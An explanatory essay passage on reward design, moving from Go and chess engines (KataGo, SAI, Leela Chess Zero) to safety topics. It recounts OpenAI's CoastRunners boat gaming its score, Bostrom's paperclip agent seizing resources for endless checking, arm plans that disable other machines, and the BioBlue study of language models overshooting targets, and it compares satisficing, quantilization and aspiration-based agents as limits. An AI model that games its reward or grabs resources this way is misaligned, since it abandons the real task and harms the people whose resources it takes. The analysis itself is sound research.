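The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board, $c$ sets how much the score matters, and $x_0$ is the score at which the curve is steepest. Wu started with $c = 0.5$ and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

With $b = 19$, $c = 0.5$ and $x_0 = 0$, winning by 10 points adds 0.154 to the reward. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so this addition is worth 7.7 percentage points of winning probability. Because $c$ is below 1, even the narrowest certain win is better than any loss, but the program will accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for more points.

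How much it will trade depends on the curve's flat ends. Suppose the program can win by 10 points for certain, or take a risk that wins by 40 if it succeeds and loses by 10 if it fails. With $x_0 = 10$, the largest risk of losing that would be worth taking is:

| Reward | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Win or lose | 0% |
| KataGo's formula with $c = 0.5$ | 12% |
| Score difference | 60% |

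Wu chose the curve because it rewards likely improvements close to the current score without giving much weight to unlikely swings in either direction.

#### Moving the centre of the curve

A fixed curve would again give KataGo little incentive to play for points once it had a big lead. At 40 points ahead with $x_0 = 0$, another 2 points are worth only 0.3 percentage points of winning probability. KataGo therefore resets $x_0$ at the start of every search to the score its network predicts. This makes the next 2 points worth 1.7 percentage points whether the program is 4 points ahead or 40.

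This differs from the capped rewards for robots, which stay flat once the robot is inside the tolerance. KataGo's reward levels off within any one search, but the centre of the curve moves with its lead, so there is always an incentive to gain a little more. The same incentive applies when KataGo is behind, which discourages pointless threats.

Wu's experiments don't show how much the score reward weakens KataGo's ability to win, because none of the training runs removed that reward. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a leading program from Facebook, in 239 of 400 games with equal amounts of search, so the effect can't have been crippling. The score reward may even help training in games that are already decided. AlphaZero resigned such games, while KataGo plays them out, and Wu says the score still provides something to learn from.

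#### Predicting the score without being paid for it

One of Wu's experiments shows that the score also helps with training. KataGo's network predicts the winner, the final score and the owner of each point on the board. When Wu removed the score and ownership predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

Wu suggests that the extra predictions help the network find its mistakes. If it loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the error in its prediction for that corner shows which part of the board was responsible, which the result alone can't show. A designer can get this faster learning without rewarding the program for its margin, because the network can learn to predict the score while the search maximises only the probability of winning.

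### SAI's imaginary handicap

SAI gets larger wins without adding a reward for the score. It pretends that it is in a closer game. Its network estimates the probability of winning as

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}},$$

where $x$ is the number of bonus points the player has, $\alpha$ is the expected lead on the board, and $\beta$ is larger when the outcome is more certain. The program can then ask how likely it would be to win if it had to give the opponent 5 or 10 extra points.

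Suppose SAI is 10 points ahead, counting komi, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Its chance of winning is 99.3%, and wasting 2 points lowers that to 98.2%. If SAI evaluates the position as though it had given away 10 points, its chance starts at 50% and the same mistake lowers it to 27%, so the search penalizes the mistake much more heavily.

The network wouldn't learn how the probability changes with $x$ from results at a single komi. After some games, Morandin and colleagues therefore go back to an earlier position, change the komi to make the position about even, and have the program play a new game from there. About a third of the training games start this way. The network trains on lopsided positions in which either player might still win, and every reward remains a plain win or loss.

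#### What the larger wins cost

SAI averages its chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps, which two settings, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, determine. A setting of 0 corresponds to the real komi, and a setting of 1 corresponds to the handicap that would make the position even. With both at 1, SAI always plays as though the game were balanced and tries to gain every point it can.

In their 9×9 experiments, Morandin and colleagues also tried a version that uses the handicap only when it estimates its chance of winning to be above 50%. The table gives its results as White, averaged over three networks. The margins cover only the games it won.

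| Setting ($\lambda$, $\mu$) | Wins against itself | Margin | Wins against a weaker network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Against the weaker network, the mildest setting gained 10 points with no measurable drop in winning probability. Against an equal opponent, it gained almost 9 points but its winning probability fell by 5 percentage points, because a stronger opponent can exploit the extra risk taken to win by more.

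The margins are averaged over won games only, so turning narrow wins into losses would also raise them. This effect explains very little of the gain. Even if every win that disappeared at the mildest setting had been by half a point, the average margin against an equal opponent would have risen only from 8.9 to about 9.6.

To beat human players, the researchers set both of SAI's parameters to 0. SAI beat a professional 3–0 and won four of five games against a very strong amateur, but it also made some of the wasteful moves that the other settings are meant to prevent.

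#### Pretending to be ahead

When SAI is losing, it can also give itself imaginary bonus points and play as if the game were closer. In one test, the opponent started with two stones on the board, and a larger komi for SAI partly offset that advantage. Two of the three networks won less than 5% of these games with the real komi, but won 12.0% and 22.5% at $\lambda = 0.5$. The third network's results did not noticeably change, and raising $\lambda$ to 1 gave no further improvement for any of the three.

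The opponent here was weaker than SAI and likely to make mistakes, so waiting for one made sense, even though it seems to contradict the advice that a losing player should seek complications. Morandin and colleagues used the setting to keep SAI playing solidly until a mistake came. A win-or-lose program trained by self-play learns by playing an opponent as good as itself. Waiting would achieve nothing against such an opponent, so the program may take desperate risks too soon. Results were inconsistent with less extreme handicaps, and the benefit may be limited to positions that look almost hopeless.

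### Slow wins in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, but a player can win quickly or slowly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, learns from wins, draws and losses. It gets the same reward for mate in 5 moves as for mate in 40, so the reward doesn't favor faster wins, just as an undiscounted success reward doesn't favor a robot arm finishing its task sooner.

A chess program can't delay a win forever, because either player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. With a king and rook against a lone king, a player can always force mate within 16 moves, so the program could wander for about 30 moves and still win. The rule acts as a time limit. Delay risks the win only near the end, and a program that doesn't look far enough ahead may start the mate too late.

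In 2020, users of the program complained about this style of play in a forum thread started by a user called 123, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* One reply said the results were already good and the games were "just ugly". Another explained that the program gives away pieces when it calculates that this won't change the result. Others insisted that its endgames were objectively weak, but the tests posters exchanged used different networks and very different amounts of search, so the thread doesn't settle whether the endgames were weak.

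One contributor raised a more serious objection than ugliness, citing a tournament game in which the program gave up its queen in a position that was probably drawn either way. The sacrifice made no difference against a perfect opponent, but it gave up most of the chances to beat a fallible one. He suggested training the program against weaker and stronger opponents as well as equal ones, so that it would learn which drawn positions offer better chances of winning.

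#### Predicting how many moves remain

To address slow wins, the developers added another output to the network, the moves-left head, which predicts how many more moves the game will last. The program can use this prediction to favor moves that end the game sooner.

The prediction of game length comes from recorded self-play games, so it reflects how long such games usually last, not the shortest route to mate. It is most useful as a tie-breaker, with a weight small enough that it only decides between moves with almost equal chances of winning. With a large weight, the program would accept a greater risk of not winning in order to finish sooner, as it would with a low discount factor.

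KataGo has an even simpler tie-breaker for Go, where a game ends when both players pass. If passing and playing on would lead to the same score, a tiny bias makes the program pass. Wu reports that this slightly speeds up the end of the game.

Other suggestions in 123's thread were to hand the position to a conventional chess program when few pieces remain, or to add a small bonus for moves such as pawn advances. One user recalled that earlier attempts to make the endgames look better had weakened the program.

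#### What perfect endgame records can measure

Researchers can check chess endgames exactly with tablebases, databases that list the correct result and best moves for every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million positions.

A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the results for a strong network when it chose moves without search and when it searched 400 positions per move.

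| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and rook against king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| All nine types tested | 20,687,264 | 47,586 | 714 |

With search, the program made a mistake in about one position in 29,000. It made none at all in the three-piece endgames.

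These figures don't measure how quickly a program wins. A program could move its rook safely back and forth, keep a won position won on every move, and get a perfect score without ever checkmating its opponent. The tablebases list the number of moves to mate, so researchers could measure the delay. Haque and colleagues leave this for future work, including how often the program would run into the 50-move rule.

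The test also evaluates each move in isolation. A program that errs once in 29,000 random positions may err at a different rate in real games, because the positions it reaches depend on its earlier moves. Drifting also means making more moves before winning, each of which could be a mistake. At an independent risk of 1 in 29,000 per move, 40 extra moves would add a risk of only about 0.14%, so drifting in these small endgames mostly affects the program's style of play.

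However, small endgames may be unusually easy. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested the AlphaZero method on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game where players take turns removing pieces from a grid. Researchers can compute the correct play exactly in both games, and the method's play was strong but not perfect. A policy rewarded only for results can therefore fall short both in moves that don't affect the result and in moves that do.

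### A boat that never finished the race

A Go program that maximises its score has to win to get a positive one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game whose score has no such connection with the task. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress toward the finish.

OpenAI trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

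A Go program trained on the score may take too many risks to win by more, but its points still measure how well it did at Go. Once the boat had found the lagoon, its points no longer measured how well it raced, so more training would only have made it better at circling.

Suppose the boat hits a target worth 1 point every 30 steps, starting 30 steps from now, and the finish is 500 steps away, with no targets counted on the way. Finishing is then the better choice only if the bonus for it exceeds the following amounts.

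| Discount factor | Bonus needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 433 |
| 0.999 | 54 |
| 0.9999 | 350 |
| 1 | No bonus is large enough |

The bonus required to make finishing worth more than circling is smallest at an intermediate discount factor. At a low discount factor, the bonus loses almost all its weight because the finish is so far away, while at a high one, the points from circling add up for longer. A designer who tunes the discount factor for some other reason could easily move away from the intermediate value. Letting each target count only once would be safer, since the boat would then get nothing from a second lap of the lagoon.

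## What an agent still maximises when success is all or nothing

If the boat could score each target only once, its score would have an upper limit. A success-only reward has one too, since no episode can earn more than 1. But an agent has to act before it knows how its actions will turn out, so it maximises its expected return, which without discounting is its probability of success. Although accuracy beyond the threshold earns no extra reward, this probability can still rise toward 1. The agent should therefore accept any amount of unpenalised effort to raise it, just as Go programs give up points to make a win more certain.

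### From 99% to 99.9%

Suppose the arm ends the episode with a "done" action and gets a reward of 1 if its fingertip is in the target. Its camera is imperfect, and if the arm stops now, it will be right 99% of the time. It can raise this to 99.9% by measuring again and correcting its position.

If success earns a reward of 1, raising its probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the expected reward by 0.009. With a penalty of $c$ per step and no discounting, $k$ extra steps are worth taking for this gain only if $ck < 0.009$. With discounting and no penalty, they are worth taking only if $0.999\,\gamma^k > 0.99$.

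| Cost of delay | Extra steps worth taking |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Penalty of 0.00001 per step | Fewer than 900 |
| Penalty of 0.001 per step | Fewer than 9 |
| Penalty of 0.01 per step | None |
| γ = 0.9999 | Up to 90 |
| γ = 0.999 | Up to 9 |
| γ = 0.99 | None |

If steps carry no penalty, the arm should take a million steps to gain the last 0.9 percentage points of success probability. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, the penalty for a single step exceeds that gain. Discounting has nearly the same effect here as a penalty of $1-\gamma$ per step, because each step of delay removes that share of a reward the arm is almost sure to get.

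The arm can also check more than once. If each check takes 10 steps and removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, successive checks add 0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and so on to the chance of success. If the reward does not penalise effort, another check is always slightly better, but an arm that never stops gets nothing, so there is no best time to stop.

Even a tiny penalty fixes this. At 0.0001 per step, each check lowers the return by 0.001, so the arm should check once and finish. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller adds only two more checks.

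### Ten paperclips and endless checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to agents far more capable than a robot arm. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable agent could have a very modest one. In his later book *Superintelligence*, he argues that a modest goal would not make such an agent safe.

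*Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, because it might have miscounted or its memories might be false. The goal limits the number of paperclips but not the resources the agent uses to check them, so it could turn most resources into means of pursuing its goal, at people's expense. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion".

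If software ends the episode when it detects success, an agent that maximises reward has no reason to check its work afterwards, because nothing it does later can change the return. Before then, it still maximises the chance that the detector reports success, perhaps by clearing away anything that might interfere or by triggering the detector without doing the task. Ending the episode also doesn't remove the reason to check for an agent whose goal is that ten paperclips exist, because that goal doesn't depend on reward.

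A penalty on effort gives a more general limit, as the arm's checks illustrate, but it has to cover the kind of effort the agent uses. If an agent can run a thousand checks in parallel, it incurs the same per-step penalty as it would for one. The designer would also have to penalise the use of energy, materials and machines, and think of all of them in advance.

Extra effort can also put the goal at risk. Suppose the agent has a one in a million doubt that it has succeeded, and seizing a factory to do more checks has a one in 100,000 chance of provoking someone to destroy the paperclips. Seizing the factory would lower the probability of success. I find this reply the least reassuring of the three, because a more powerful agent might be able to reduce the risk of resistance below its remaining doubt.

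### Does a trained policy pursue its reward?

The calculations so far assume an agent that compares expected returns and picks the highest. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that reinforcement learning normally produces such an agent. During training, reward changes the network so that some actions become more likely. Turner argues that the trained network need not value reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

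On this view, the arm makes a second check only if training reinforced that habit, and training provides only weak evidence that the habit helps. In 300 attempts, an arm with a 99% success rate fails about 3 times on average, and one with a 99.9% rate fails about 0.3 times. Training might therefore never teach the extra check, even if checking carried no penalty.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from experience, without a model of the environment to plan with. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Planning systems are the clearest case. A program that searches ahead and compares estimated chances of winning will choose a move with a 99.9% chance over one with a 99%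 chance, whichever move its network alone would favour.

Part of the dispute comes from using "target" both for what the training algorithm increases and for what the trained policy tries to bring about. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training stops, an agent only chooses actions, whereas an agent that is still learning is also changed by feedback. A policy that keeps training after deployment could therefore still pick up the habit of checking.

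Turner's argument also leaves part of Bostrom's unrefuted. If training produced a policy that planned to make ten paperclips exist, it would have a reason to keep checking that they did, even if it did not aim for reward.

### Rules that aim for enough

A designer could instead drop the instruction to maximise. Suppose the arm has four plans, and we know how often human operators use each one:

| Plan | Probability of success | Share of human use |
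|---|---|---|
| Reach once | 90% | 60% |
| Approach slowly | 97% | 30% |
| Approach slowly and check | 99% | 9.9% |
| Disable every other machine in the room, then approach and check | 99.99% | 0.1% |

A maximiser disables the machines. A satisficer accepts any policy whose expected return reaches a chosen level $e$:

$$V^\pi(s_0) \ge e.$$

At $e = 0.95$, approaching slowly and checking are both good enough, but unfortunately so is disabling the machines. The rule doesn't specify which acceptable policy to use, and the maximising policy is always acceptable if the level is achievable. What a satisficer does therefore depends on how it searches for a policy. If the designer sets $e$ above 0.99, only disabling the machines, alone or mixed with other plans, is good enough.

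#### Quantilization

A quantilizer chooses at random from the best part of a base distribution, such as the record of what people do. If $\beta(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, and $q$ is the share of the distribution to keep, then

$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} \beta(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At $q = 10\%$, the top share consists of checking, which the arm does 99% of the time, and disabling the machines, which it does 1% of the time. No action can become more than $1/q$ times (here, ten times) as likely as it was in the base distribution.

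The protection is limited by how safe the base distribution is. Over 100 independent attempts, the probability of disabling the machines at least once is about 10% for human operators and 63% for the quantilizer. A smaller $q$ makes the arm more reliable at its task but brings it closer to a maximiser, and at $q = 0.1\%$ it disables the machines every time.

#### Aspirations

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, whose co-authors include Jobst Heitzig, describe agents that try to bring expected totals into an acceptable range. The designer chooses one or more quantities to track, none of which the agent has to maximise, and a convex set $\mathcal{E}_0$ of acceptable values, called the aspiration. The agent must follow a policy with

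$$V^\pi(s_0) \in \mathcal{E}_0,$$

where $V^\pi(s_0)$ now lists the expected total of each quantity. In one of their examples, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

For the paperclip agent, the aspiration could be an expected number of paperclips between 9.5 and 10.5. If the agent is 99% sure that it has made ten and otherwise has none, the expected number is 9.9. Another check might raise this to 9.99, but 9.9 is already within the range, so the agent has no reason to check under this rule. An agent that also targets ten but maximises the probability of having exactly that many would still gain from checking.

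To follow the rule over many steps, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve from each state and after each action. Suppose its target is an expected total of 10. One action allows expected totals from 0 to 8, and another allows 12 to 20. The agent can pick each action with probability one half, then aim for 8 after the first or 12 after the second.

Once it has acted and seen the new state $s'$, it has to update its aim. If it was aiming for $e$, its new aim is

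$$e' = V_{\min}(s') + \frac{e-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}\bigl[V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\bigr].$$

Here $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals the agent could expect after choosing the action, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the same bounds from the new state. An aim three quarters of the way up the old range stays three quarters of the way up the new one. On average over the possible next states, the agent's gain on the step plus its new aim equals its old aim. When the aim is an interval, the algorithm shifts it in a similar way and shrinks it if it no longer fits.

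Shrinking the aspiration interval can make the agent less of a maximiser over time. With a single quantity and an interval that runs up to the highest achievable value, the agent starts as a satisficer. In later states, the top of the interval may fall below the maximum, and the agent then cannot maximise.

However, the guarantee covers only expected totals. A coin toss between no paperclips and 20 has an expected total of 10, so it fulfils the aspiration without ever producing exactly 10. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low.

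The effect of an upper limit also depends on which quantity is limited. If the arm's probability of success had to lie between 95% and 98%, the arm would have to fail at least 2% of the time, and it could still disable the machines on 60% of attempts if it reached only once on the rest. For probabilities, Dima and colleagues instead set a minimum for desired events and a maximum for undesired ones. The arm might have to succeed at least 95% of the time and damage other equipment at most 1% of the time. This limits how often the arm can use the extreme plan, but only because the designer listed damage as an undesired event.

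To guard against harms that nobody listed, they propose further criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. The agent could stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising these measures, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with lower-scoring actions more likely to be picked.

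The proven version of the method requires a complete model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. With one quantity, the agent also has to work out the policy that maximises it to find the top of the quantity's range, even if the agent never follows that policy. Preliminary experiments suggest that reinforcement learning could estimate the ranges without such a model.

### Language models with a level to hold

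In homeostasis, living things keep many quantities, such as body temperature, near a particular level, and too much is as harmful as too little. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that alignment researchers have discussed such goals too rarely.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a quantity in a simulated body near a target of 100. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps. At every step, the prompt showed the current level, and the model decided how much to consume. Random changes moved the level up or down, but the model could only raise it, so when the level was too high the model had to wait. Small deviations from the target had no penalty.

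With one quantity, both models mostly stayed near the target and waited when they should. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one of them far above its target. The paper includes excerpts from three such runs by GPT-4o mini:

| Run | Step when sustained or repeated overshooting began | Distance above target at step 100 | Other quantity's distance above target |
|---|---|---|---|
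| Trial 2 | 67 | 131 | 3 |
| Trial 4 | 42 | 227 | 5 |
| Trial 6 | 8 | 10,978 | 3 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' failures systematically resemble those of a runaway optimiser, and that the models are not just losing track of the task. They also suggest that the models may be copying patterns in their own earlier answers, and the numbers fit this explanation better. In trial 6, the model consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units on successive steps, and 310, 315, 320 and 325 near the end. The supply was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise consumption could have asked for a million units at once. In trial 4, the amounts near the end counted down from 10 to 3, which is inconsistent with maximising.

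The models counted in the same way in a task without a fixed target, where they divided 10 units per step between two resources, each with diminishing rewards. In one run, GPT-4o mini began with an even split, then chose 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, and it was still choosing 0 and 10 at step 100. It had been told in the prompt that balancing the resources was beneficial.

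These results are weak evidence about the finite-goal argument. Bostrom's agent would make ten paperclips and then keep checking, whereas these models overshot a level they could read at every step. Both are small models from 2024, and neither was trained on the rewards in the test. The paper gives no failure rates, so we can't tell from the excerpts how common the overshooting was.

The models received the whole history of each run, although the current levels were enough to choose well. An easy way to test the copying explanation would be to give them only the current levels. If the overshooting disappeared, their own earlier answers would be the likely cause.
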